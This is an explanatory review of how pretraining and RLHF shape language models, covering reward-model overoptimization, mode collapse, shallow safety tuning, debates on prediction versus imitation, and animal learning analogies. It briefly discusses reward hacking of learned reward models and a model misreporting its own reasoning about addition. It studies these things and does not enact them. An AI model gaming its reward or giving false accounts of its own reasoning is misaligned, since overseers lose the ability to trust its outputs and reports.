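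One likely cause is that the reward model learns rules that hold only for ordinary replies. If longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may give high scores to answers that are far too long. It usually learns from replies written by the starting model or a similar one, so its scores are probably most reliable for replies like those. A language model that stays close to imitation therefore also keeps writing replies that the reward model can score more reliably.

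In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the KL penalty improved the true score no more than stopping training early did, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also concludes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar decline, fitted by the same formula, in methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

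### Less varied replies

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's replies more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had them write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a single post were much more alike in wording and meaning than those from a model trained only on example summaries, though they contradicted each other about as often. RLHF also improved the summaries, including those of news articles, which the models had not trained on.

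The formula for the ideal result suggests one explanation. Suppose the reward model scores one summary 0.1 points higher than another, which corresponds to a predicted 52.5% chance that people will prefer it. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and his co-authors used, the formula multiplies that summary's probability relative to the other's by exp(2), or about 7.4. Small and perhaps meaningless differences in score can therefore remove much of the variety.

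When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, which should have restored some variety if this were the whole explanation, the summaries became both worse and less varied. Their training evidently did not reach the ideal result, so the formula is a poor guide to how much variety a real model will keep. They found no meaningful difference in variety on a second task, following general instructions, though their measures may not suit its longer replies. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* adds that training on examples and training on rewards affect different kinds of variety.

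The same sharpening could explain why post-training makes a model's confidence less accurate. If a model is 60% sure of one answer and 40% sure of another, and the reward model scores the first 1 point higher, the first answer's probability rises to 99.6% at β = 0.2. The model has learned which answer people prefer but has no new evidence that the answer is true. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, reports that RLHF shifts probability towards answers that were already more likely.

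### Is the change superficial?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style or format to use when responding to users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and tested it by training a base model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 good examples, without reinforcement learning. People judged its replies at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

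That is impressive for 1,000 examples, but GPT-4's reply was still better in 57% of cases. The training data included only 13 examples of harmful requests. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Style was apparently easier to teach than good conduct in difficult cases.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how tuning changes a model's choice of individual tokens. They had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts, then checked at each position how highly the base model ranked the token the chat model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed most were often words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here", which set the style of a reply or begin a refusal. Strong base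 models also performed about as well as their tuned versions when given a prompt with an instruction and as few as three carefully written examples.

These percentages make the two models look more alike than they would be in use, because at every position the base model was given what the chat model had written so far, as in teacher forcing. In a 100-token reply, about eight of the chat model's tokens would fall outside the base model's top three. A different choice at any of them could change the rest of the reply, for example from a refusal to an answer if the token is "cannot".

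Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested models on tasks with objectively right answers. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. On new school mathematics problems, the first got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their replies, it chose the first model's 84.4% of the time and the second model's 0.24% of the time. Much of the evidence for the hypothesis came from comparisons of this kind, which a model can evidently win with a pleasant style even when its answer is wrong. Separately, about 100 examples were enough to correct most formatting errors, while reasoning kept improving with thousands more.

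The second model might have learned new mathematics, or it might have become better at using what it already knew. To make such claims testable, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use the model's weights. The program's length includes any prompt, training data or changes to the weights. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes produced strong results on some tasks. By comparison, a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

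Programs generally had to be megabytes or gigabytes long to reach a base model's best performance, but after post-training much shorter ones could reach the same level. This suggests that both sides were partly right. Pretraining supplies most of what a model needs for these tasks, and post-training makes it much easier to use. But the tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the result is weaker evidence about values. The instruction "always take the seller's side" is only 29 bytes long, but it could change almost every recommendation a shopping assistant makes.

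Training for safety also tends to concentrate its effect near the start of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the KL divergence between base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on answers to 330 harmful requests. It was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), however, describes training in stages that made the effect between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strong as standard training on preferred and rejected answers did.

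### Why a small KL divergence can be a large change in conduct

KL divergence depends only on the probabilities, not on what the text is about. If a model used to do something with probability p and now always does it, but is otherwise unchanged, the divergence is ln(1/p). A model that always wrote "returned" in the wallet example would differ from the original by only 1.2 nats, although the original describes a person who often keeps the wallet and the new model describes a person who always returns it.

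| Probability before | Divergence if the model now always does it | Score advantage needed to reach 50%, at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 nats | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 0.9 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 nats | 4.1 |

Even the last change averages only 0.07 nats per token over a 300-token reply. If that change occurred on only one prompt in 10,000, the average over all prompts would be about 0.002 nats per reply. Researchers could easily miss a difference that small, even if those prompts mattered most. A change of style throughout a long reply, however, could produce a large divergence without affecting what the model does for the user. Gao and his co-authors make both points and warn against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods have optimised a model.

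The last column of the table shows how much protection the imitation prior gives. Making a kind of bad behaviour ten times rarer in the starting model raises the score advantage that behaviour needs by β ln 10, or about 0.46 points at β = 0.2. The protection therefore grows slowly as the behaviour gets rarer. It is also proportional to β, so it would be much weaker in training on checkable tasks without a strong penalty.

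## Whether predicting people means thinking like them, from 2023

A model can produce text close to human writing without producing it the way people do. It might predict what a kind person would write by going through something like that person's reasoning, in which case some of the concern for others in that reasoning may become part of how the model works. But if it predicts the person from the outside, as a poker player reads an opponent, it may represent kindness only as a trait of other people.

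### Yudkowsky's argument

In April 2023, Yudkowsky argued in a short essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that we shouldn't expect a model trained on human text to think like a human. He was replying to people who thought such a model could never become smarter than the people who wrote the text.

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. To write "8633, 89, 97", a person picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them. A model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the primes. If the product came last, the model would only have to multiply. With 100-digit primes, multiplying is still easy for a computer, but a model that couldn't factor the product would have a loss of more than 200 nats on the first prime.

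Lists of hashes pose the same problem. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters and is designed to be practically impossible to reverse. If the hash comes first, a model can predict the text that follows only by reversing the hash. A system that only had to produce a convincing list could choose the text first and then compute its hash.

Much ordinary text is harder to predict than to write. A scientist can copy a result from an instrument, but a model can't predict that result well unless it has learned something about the experiment. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, quotes a 2023 interview in which Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives an example from Yudkowsky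 and Soares, in which doctors write case histories of a new disease that they don't understand. The doctors record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later that he had a fever. To predict the fever reliably, a model would need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had.

Human mistakes make prediction harder. Suppose a pupil adds the numerators and the denominators and writes that 3/4 + 1/2 = 4/6. A predictor has to foresee that this pupil will make this particular mistake, which is harder than making it. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them, errors included, without being prone to those errors herself.

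He concludes that the loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. He also concludes that predicting human text is a different and harder task than being a human, so it would be surprising if a model learned to do it by thinking as humans do.

### What the argument establishes

The claim that there is no ceiling at human level follows from the formula for the loss. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on what people can do. For example, suppose a text lists numbers, each followed by its prime factors. The number 8633 determines its factors, 89 and 97, so the text after it has very little entropy, however hard the factoring is.

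Training may still never produce an ability, even if that ability would improve prediction. Gradient descent works by small steps, and each one has to lower the loss. A slightly better understanding of a disease gives slightly better predictions of its symptoms, but partial progress toward reversing a good hash function usually doesn't improve predictions at all, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

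Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, accepted that predicting text has no ceiling at human level but rejected the inference about human-like thought. He argued that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that this task has no ceiling either. For example, a friend of his who worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson had to predict what huge numbers of particle collisions would look like after detectors and computers had processed them. With unlimited resources, predicting all text and predicting all sense data would both amount to understanding everything anyone can understand. It therefore seemed to Kulveit that "harder than being a human" compares things with no common scale.

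He thought it mattered more that brains and networks both have limited resources, which they must use where they reduce error most efficiently. To predict the pupil's 4/6, a model could learn the correct way to add fractions and, separately, how this pupil goes wrong. Or it could just learn the pupil's rule, which gives the same prediction with less work. But predicting random slips would be like predicting lottery numbers, so a limited model would not devote many resources to it.

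One commenter made a similar point with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving a famous theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games has done nothing impressive. We can therefore infer little about how a system does a task imperfectly from how hard the task is to do perfectly.

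Yudkowsky's actress analogy has some experimental support. Joshi and his co-authors trained small networks on equations from truthful and untruthful speakers, and found that classifiers could extract the true answer even when the network was predicting a false one. But the networks also had to predict many truthful speakers, so they needed the true answers anyway.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had only meant to rebut the idea that imitation limits a model to the ability of the people it imitates. He agreed that the model's task is not harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve, if both must be done perfectly. The argument resumed more than a year later, when readers of LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, reviewed it. One accused him of making a bold claim and retreating to a weaker one when challenged. Another thought the essay reached a correct conclusion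 by an invalid step, and that readers had voted for it partly because its author was famous. A defender said that "harder than being an actual human" meant only that a model with human ability would still have room to improve, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this.

On that reading, the essay works as a reply to the people it was written for but gives little reason to expect inhuman thinking. One of the reviewers noted that such an expectation depends on whether the training task is different, not on whether it is harder. Even a different task can have a fairly human solution if copying human reasoning is an efficient way to predict what people write.

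### People against models at guessing the next token

Even small language models were already better than people at predicting the next token. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people play a game of guessing each next token in web text before seeing it. The players were right 29% of the time, and GPT-3 was right 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, beat every player. Practice didn't help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

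The game was somewhat unfair to people, who don't naturally divide text into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. In a second game, players judged how likely each of two tokens was to be the real one, and they did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. That result partly reflects how bad most people are at stating probabilities. Critics also objected that a deliberate guess may not reveal how well the brain predicts language without conscious effort. But a study of a podcast transcript by Ariel Goldstein and colleagues found a similar though smaller gap. The combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, and GPT-2 was right 36% of the time.

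These small models were far worse than people at writing a coherent page. Writing one requires only a single good continuation at each point, but predicting text well requires the right probability for every plausible continuation, including rare names and habits of punctuation. Much of the models' advantage in prediction may come from broad knowledge of this kind, and *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* notes that a model could have this knowledge and still plan badly.

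The results fit the claim that there is no ceiling, because models passed human scores at prediction years ago and kept improving. They also make the difficulty of a task weaker evidence that a system performing it is intelligent, since GPT-Neo-125M predicted the next token better than humans but was not very good at anything else.

### Outplaying the players

A model can also outperform everyone it learned from for a much simpler reason. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small networks to predict the next character in written records of online chess games, without giving them a board or the rules. One network trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

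The first two networks reached a rating of about 1500. A player with that rating should score roughly 95% against one rated 1000. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The improvement depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours the most probable move. At temperature 1, the software picks each move with the probability the model gave it. At temperature t, it raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1, so at a temperature near zero it nearly always plays the most probable move.

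Suppose that in some position weak players find the best move 40% of the time. Their other moves may be spread over six different blunders, at 10% each, or they may all fall into the same trap. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly would then play the best move this often:

| What the players do wrong | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six different blunders, 10% each | 40% | 73% | 100% |
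| One shared blunder, 60% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

At temperature 1 the model plays each move as often as the players do on average, so its average result equals the average of theirs and is no better than the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case where all players face the same positions. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote, which removes errors that differ from player to player and amplifies errors that most of them share. The vote also helps if one player understands openings and another endgames, provided each one's mistakes elsewhere are spread over different moves.

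The networks surpassed the players in their training data only at low temperatures. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the share of moves that a strong chess program ranked best from 23% to 30%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where a blunder would have done serious damage. Zhang and his colleagues think the third network failed to improve because stronger players vary less in their moves. In their view, a player rated 1000 may resemble one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a careless one rated 2000. Moves in common positions did vary less in the games of the higher-rated groups.

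Writers share popular misconceptions, so most would vote that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Zhang and his co-authors also say their results give no evidence of solutions a human expert couldn't have found. Their networks didn't need a strange way of thinking about chess to beat the players.

Better prediction alone would not have produced this improvement, because a perfect predictor reproduces the blunders as often as people make them. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) applies the same reasoning to knowledge. Even if a base model had worked out how to make advanced AI safe, it would not continue "The solution to alignment is" with the answer, because on today's web people follow that phrase by saying that nobody knows. Presenting the text as a textbook from 2050 doesn't help much either, since the pages that begin that way today are mostly discussions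 of prompts or eccentric forum posts. So the loss may reward a model for working out more than any writer knew while training it to write only what a writer would have written, though reinforcement learning can change what it writes.

The essay also doubts that text alone is enough to identify what caused it. Many different theories of human psychology might predict the same web pages about equally well, and scientists choose between such theories by running experiments, which a model in pretraining can't do. If so, a model could predict people very accurately using a wrong theory of them, and the errors might appear only in situations that people rarely write about.

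### How models reach their answers

Another commenter on the dispute asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or does that thinking by making such predictions. One way to find out is to ask the model how a news story will end, then have it write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the story before forecasting again, and compare the two forecasts. If the written reasoning improves the forecast, part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps, which help it for the same reasons they help people.

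Writing out the steps helps language models a great deal in mathematics. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave school mathematics problems to PaLM, a base model with 540 billion weights. It solved 18% when the examples in its prompt showed only answers and 57% when they also showed the working. PaLM had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so it had evidently learned human methods in pretraining and could use them when prompted to.

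The network's computation for each token is less familiar. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) describes a study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains, and it does this in a way no person would describe counting. It represents the count as a position along a coiled curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the line width by rotating one such curve against another.

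Alexander doesn't think this makes the model alien, because human brains also do strange things at that level. The cells that track a person's location appear to represent it on a shape like the surface of a doughnut, but people aren't aware of this as they move around. He argues that the training task shapes the machinery without appearing in the thoughts, just as evolution selected for reproduction but people don't think about sex when they do arithmetic. He thinks a fair comparison has to look at brains and models at the same level, so odd geometry in a network isn't evidence that its reasoning is odd.

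Comparisons with brain recordings have a similar limitation. Goldstein and his colleagues used GPT-2's internal representations of words to predict some of the brain activity of people listening to a podcast. That suggests GPT-2 and the brain represent language in partly similar ways, but it doesn't show that they go through the same steps when they solve a problem or decide what to do.

More direct evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin, the same two steps a person would probably take. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

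To add 36 and 59, however, one part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and together these gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. People explain addition this way, and the model had learned that explanation separately from its own method. Likewise, if the model refused to tell a lie, it might give the reasons a person would give, whatever had actually produced the refusal.

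## Whether any animal learns this way, 2023 to 2026

Even when a model and a person reach an answer by similar steps, they may have learned those steps very differently. Byrnes, who criticised "AI is easy to control", thinks the difference is fundamental. A base model's prediction of what a writer will do next is also what the model does next, and he argues that nothing in a brain works this way. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes a similar claim about animals in general.

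### Predicting a sound and making it

A person who hears "good" may predict the sound "morning", but that predicted sound doesn't contain the commands they must send to the lips, tongue and larynx to say it. A base model doesn't need this extra step, because it reads and writes the same tokens.

Byrnes made this argument in his December 2023 reply to Pope and Belrose. In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025) he called pretraining "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". He argues that people copy one another because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire comes from the brain's reward signals. Someone who sees a person take up skateboarding becomes more likely to try it if they admire that person and less likely if they despise them, although the observation is the same.

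He also imagines an observer with no social instincts who sees a man called Ahmed queue and come away with ice cream. The observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queueing leads to it, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already like ice cream.

People probably don't copy others only because they want to. In a 2000 experiment, Marcel Brass and colleagues had people lift one of two fingers in response to a number while they watched a hand on a screen. People responded more slowly when the hand lifted the other finger, so seeing a movement seems to prepare someone somewhat to make it, even if they have no wish to copy it. But the delay was short, and people still mostly lifted the correct finger.

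A base model's directness also depends on how people use it. The network outputs only probabilities, which people can use to generate text or to compress a file. Generating text from them requires no further training, whereas a baby takes months to learn which mouth movements make which sounds.

Byrnes estimates that 99% of a current model's skilled behaviour comes from imitation. His example, which he calls somewhat made up, is a difficult proof that an untrained network would write with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, RLHF to 1%, and RLVR to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining supplies 108 of the 114 nats of improvement, which is 95% rather than 99%. The remaining 5%, from RLHF and RLVR, still makes the proof 300 times as likely, so a model that almost never found it now often does. Byrnes says his estimate may stop being true if developers scale up RLVR enough.

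### Sutton's claim about nature

In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature". Supervised learning means training on examples of the right output. Most researchers call pretraining self-supervised because nobody has to label the text. Sutton counts it as supervised because the model learns from the next token what it should say, not how the world will respond to what it says.

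Sutton pointed out that babies wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use. They may want to make the same sound as their mother, but they have no examples of the actions that would produce it. He said animals learn in two basic ways, by finding out which events follow which and by trial and error. He dismissed school as a late exception, since squirrels learn all about the world without it. When Patel brought up skills that hunters can only learn by copying their elders, Sutton agreed but called this a small addition to the older processes.

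He also objected that a language model in use never learns from being wrong about what happens next. If a user replies unexpectedly, the model's weights stay the same. Patel answered that a model can notice halfway through a problem that its approach is failing and start again. Models can do this, but they carry nothing over to the next conversation unless someone saves the text or trains on it.

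Byrnes and Sutton both accept that brains learn to predict, but they deny that this learning produces actions by itself. Evidence that animals predict therefore doesn't refute them unless the prediction also becomes behaviour.

### Babies listening to syllables

Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so babies have to work out where each word ends. In *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* (1996), Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport tested whether babies could do this from statistics alone. For two minutes, babies heard a synthetic voice repeat four invented words, such as *bidaku* and *padoti*, in random order and without pauses or stress. Within a word, each syllable always led to the same next one. Any of the other three words could come next, so the last syllable of a word led to each possible next syllable with a probability of one third.

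A model that had learned these probabilities would have a loss of zero inside a word and log 3, or 1.10 nats, at the start of the next one, so its loss would mark the word boundaries.

The researchers tested what the babies had learned by playing short strings of syllables for as long as a baby kept looking at a blinking light. The 24 babies listened to the words for 8.0 seconds on average, and to the same syllables in new orders for 8.9 seconds. Babies often attend longer to unfamiliar things, so these babies had apparently noticed the difference. A second group also distinguished words from strings that joined the end of one word to the start of the next.

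Those strings had occurred less often than the words, so the babies could have relied on how often they had heard each one. *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1998) controlled for this by making some words more common than others, in order to compare words with equally frequent boundary-crossing strings. The babies still told them apart. *Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates* (2025) continues this work with newborns.

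*Statistical learning* (Aslin and Saffran, 2025) reviews thirty years of research on the subject. Children learn the sound categories of their language by about 12 months just from listening, and parents rarely correct their grammar. This is the closest match to pretraining in childhood, since babies learn from the order of other people's sounds without a reward or a teacher. But the match isn't complete, because the experiments don't establish that babies predict each syllable before they hear it. Babies might instead store groups of sounds that often occur together. Aslin and Saffran also stress that speech contains an unlimited number of possible statistics, so a learner needs inborn or earlier-learned biases to find the useful ones.

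The babies didn't speak. Learning to produce speech seems to need something more, and Aslin and Saffran cite evidence that adults' responses to babbling shape the sounds a baby makes. They also describe female zebra finches, which hear their fathers' song when young and never sing it, but months later use what they learned to recognise suitable mates. A base model can't learn a song without becoming able to produce it, because once it predicts a verse well, it will write the verse whenever the text so far leads up to it.

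### Looking for next-word prediction in the brain

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings of people reading or hearing language. The better a model was at predicting the next word, the better the researchers could predict people's brain activity from the model's internal activity. They took this as evidence that the brain's language system is also built for prediction.

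*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024) offers a different explanation. A model has to represent grammar, topic and meaning to predict words well. A brain needs to represent those things to understand a sentence, so their representations could match even if the brain never predicts the next word.

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, also looked for the guesses themselves in their podcast recordings. The listeners were nine people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the brain for medical reasons. Each word had a vector, a list of numbers reflecting which words it usually occurs with. A regression predicted brain activity from a word's vector better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the speaker began the word. When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, brain activity beforehand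 fitted the predicted word, and activity afterwards fitted the word the listeners heard.

That is weaker evidence than it looks that listeners had the next word in mind, because consecutive words are related, so a word's vector also contains information about the words before it. If a word is "Holmes", the previous one was quite likely "Sherlock", so a regression can use the vector for "Holmes" to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock" even if the listener never guessed "Holmes".

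Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested this by replacing the brain recordings with either the word vectors themselves or the sound of the speech, neither of which can predict anything. In both cases, the same regression worked before the word began, and it worked better for predictable words, as it had with brains. The corrections Goldstein and his co-authors had proposed didn't remove the effect from the sound recordings. The result for wrongly expected words may have the same cause, because a word that GPT-2 wrongly expects also fits the words before it.

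Older evidence doesn't depend on this method. *Linguistics and human brain* (2026) reports that a word's surprisal, which is the same quantity as a language model's loss on that word, reliably predicts brain responses, including the N400, an electrical response about 400 milliseconds after the word begins. A surprising word might cause a larger response because the brain had predicted something else, or because the word is harder to fit into the sentence once it arrives. The brain probably does predict during listening, but these studies can't determine how much.

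The listeners were also adults who already knew English, so even a clear prediction error wouldn't show that they had learned the language from such errors. The patients listened in silence, so they didn't say any words they predicted.

### How a finch copies its tutor

Young male zebra finches do learn to produce what they have heard. A male memorises an adult's song in about the first 35 days of life, then practises until his own song settles at about 90 days. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) points out that a bird practising alone needs some internal measure of how good each attempt was, since nobody rewards it.

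Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), found a signal of this kind in adults. While a bird sang, they played a short burst of the wrong sound over one syllable in about half its songs, so that the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake. They recorded 125 neurons in a midbrain region that produces dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. In 17 of these neurons, firing fell by about 75% after a distorted syllable and rose by about 77% when the distortion could have come but didn't. The neurons responded no differently to distorted and undistorted recordings when the bird was only listening, so their activity seemed to reflect the bird's own performance rather than the sound.

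The size of the response also depended on what the bird had come to expect. If a clean syllable scores 1 and a distorted one scores 0, a syllable distorted 49% of the time averages 0.51, so a clean version is 0.49 better than expected. For a syllable distorted 20% of the time, a clean version is only 0.20 better. Firing rose by 67% in the first case and 22% in the second, a similar ratio. The drops after distortion fitted less well, because they were about the same for both syllables when they should have been larger for the rarely distorted one.

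Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, recorded dopamine in six young male birds that were still learning to sing, after separating them from their tutors. They compared each attempt at a syllable with the version the bird eventually sang as an adult. Dopamine rose after an attempt that was much closer to the adult version than the previous 11 had been, and fell after one that was much further from it. The song then tended to shift toward the variations that had been followed by more dopamine. This fits actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system tries actions and another estimates how well they usually turn out.

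Those results are correlations, and Kasdin and his co-authors say that proving dopamine guides the learning will require targeted interference with it in young birds. Related experiments support the idea. According to *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* (2025), removing dopamine from the song area of a young bird's brain impairs copying. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found that adult song gradually deteriorated when they blocked dopamine signals at the start of each song sequence.

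Like a language model, the finch has an example to copy and an error that can be positive or negative, and it learns to imitate the song fairly faithfully. But as Byrnes and Sutton would expect, it has to find the right muscle commands by singing, because it remembers only how the song should sound, and the dopamine signal indicates only whether an attempt was better or worse than usual. One bird in Gadagkar's experiments sang a single syllable 49,716 times in 23 days.

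The finch's learning is therefore closer to RLVR than to pretraining, with a memorised song in place of the automatic check. Finches don't practise every sound they hear, and their song learning relies on specialised anatomy. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (2018) reports that fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in this region connect to the song system, and that these are the ones that signal errors in singing.

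### Correction in the cerebellum

The best counterexample to Sutton is the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps make movements accurate. David Marr and James Albus independently proposed around 1970 that it learns from a teaching signal. Each of its main output neurons, called Purkinje cells, receives more than 100,000 weak inputs that carry information about what is happening, and one very strong input called a climbing fibre. In their theory, the climbing fibre signals an error, and the inputs active just before the signal change in strength.

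Researchers have studied this most closely in blinking. An animal hears a tone, and a moment later a puff of air hits its eye. The puff makes the climbing fibre fire, which weakens the inputs that the tone had activated. After many repetitions, the Purkinje cell falls quiet at the right moment. Its normal activity holds the blink back, so the eyelid now closes just before the puff. If the experimenter then stops the puffs, climbing fibres fire less than usual when the animal blinks, and the learned blink fades, so the error signal can weaken the response as well as strengthen it.

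Dopamine in the finch signals whether an attempt was good or bad. A climbing fibre's signal is more specific, because the fibre acts on cells that control a particular movement, and its firing in effect indicates which way that movement should change. For this reason Kenji Doya proposed in 1999 that the cerebellum specialises in supervised learning, while the basal ganglia learn from reward and the cortex learns without supervision or reward. Many neuroscientists describe the cerebellum in these terms.

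Sutton could fairly reply that a puff of air is a consequence, not an example of a correct blink, so his narrower point that the animal has no demonstrator still holds. But his broader claim that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature looks wrong, at least as neuroscientists commonly use the term. The cerebellum can learn this way because its wiring already connects an irritated eye to that eye's lid. No known wiring similarly turns a word heard from someone else into the commands for saying it.

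### Brains as predictors of everything

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander rejects the contrast between human thought and next-token prediction. He argues that evolution built the brain's learning rules, much as companies design a training procedure, and that the brain then learns by predicting what it will see, hear and feel next. Someone facing a tiger predicts the next few seconds better if they know that tigers pounce. A child learns to add partly because knowing how to add helps the child predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Alexander calls this prediction of sense data a very close but not exact analogue of next-token training.

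The theory behind this is predictive processing, also called predictive coding, which holds that the brain constantly compares its predictions with what it senses and learns from the difference. The theory has wide support as an account of perception, and *Brain-AI convergence* (2026) applies it to language in the cortex. It is a good answer to people who think a next-token predictor can't really know anything. But Byrnes and Sutton can accept all of it, because predicting what someone else will say doesn't determine what you say yourself. A child who expects the teacher to say "six" may say "six", say "seven" to annoy the teacher, or keep quiet.

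Active inference, a more ambitious version of the theory, extends prediction to action. On this view, the brain raises an arm by predicting the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the muscles until the sensations match. Wants are then predictions that experience can't easily change, such as the prediction that the body will be warm and fed. If this is right, expectations turn into behaviour in brains too. Byrnes rejects the idea because he thinks brains keep expectations and wants clearly separate. Even if he is wrong, the predictions that move the arm concern a person's own body, so someone who expects Ahmed to order ice cream would still not order it as a result.

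In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) use active inference to describe language models. They think the main difference between a model and a living thing is that the model lacks a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. An animal moves and immediately sees what changed. A language model's words also have effects, since people publish them and carry out the plans they contain, but those effects reach a model's weights only if later training includes them.

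Kulveit and colleagues suggest imagining a person whose only sense is overhearing conversations, which switch every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. If this person heard "Heretics must die!", they couldn't tell whether it came from history, a fantasy novel or a video game. An animal perceives the world from one body at one time, so it rarely has to consider such different possibilities. Fantasy and current affairs look equally real to a system trained on scattered text, and the researchers think some hallucinations should be expected from it.

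A model also reads its own output as input. Some researchers compare this to delusion of control, a psychiatric symptom in which people can't distinguish their own actions from outside influences. Ortega and his co-authors found the same weakness in models trained by imitation, which treat their own guesses as evidence.

Kulveit and his co-authors expected developers to close the loop between a model's outputs and what it learns from. A model's output could end up on web pages that later models train on, developers could train on users' conversations, or a model could update continuously while in use. The first route is slow but already exists. It also weakens janus's argument that pretraining can't reward a model for steering the world. That argument holds within one training run but not strictly across several generations of models. Kulveit and his co-authors predicted that tighter loops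 would make models more aware of themselves and more inclined to make the world fit their predictions, but they offered no experiments, so this remains speculation.

### What has no known counterpart

The animal cases differ from pretraining in different places:

| Learner | What it learns to match | What the error specifies | Does a prediction of someone else become its own action? |
|---|---|---|---|
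| Base model | The next token, from millions of writers | A correction for every token in the vocabulary | Yes |
| Baby hearing syllables | The speech around it | Not known | No |
| Adult listener | Probably the next word | How surprising the word was | No |
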